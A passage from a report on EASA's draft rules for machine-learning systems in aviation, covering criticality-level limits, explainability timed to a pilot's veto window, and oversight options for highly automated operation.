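The concept paper also restricts how critical a machine-learning system can be. Aviation software levels run from A, where a failure could do the most harm, to E. The agency said it would at first accept no systems trained on labelled examples at level A or B, and would accept systems that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D.

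This limit is sensible but relies on the manufacturer's hazard assessment. Boeing classified unwanted stabiliser movement by MCAS as "major", which usually corresponds to level C. A machine-learning system with the same classification could fall within the agency's limit. If the classification depends on the assumption that pilots will respond immediately, so does the decision to allow the system.

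The paper also calls for explanations that suit the user. It defines explainability partly by timing, because a pilot who has ten seconds to veto an action cannot use an explanation that takes twenty seconds to read.

### Rules still in draft

The concept papers are not binding. However, EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the first two to particular certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the ordinary rules do not fully cover.

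EASA took the first step towards general rules in November 2025, when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) described this as the first of two stages and reported that the public had three months to comment.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online essay about the draft, the draft offers two forms of oversight for that level. In one, a remote person intervenes only after an alert. In the other, a separate system replaces the human supervisor, so that system, rather than a person, has the power to stop the automation.

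In September 2026, the 2025 specifications were still a proposal. That month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said that putting a human "in the loop" was not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.
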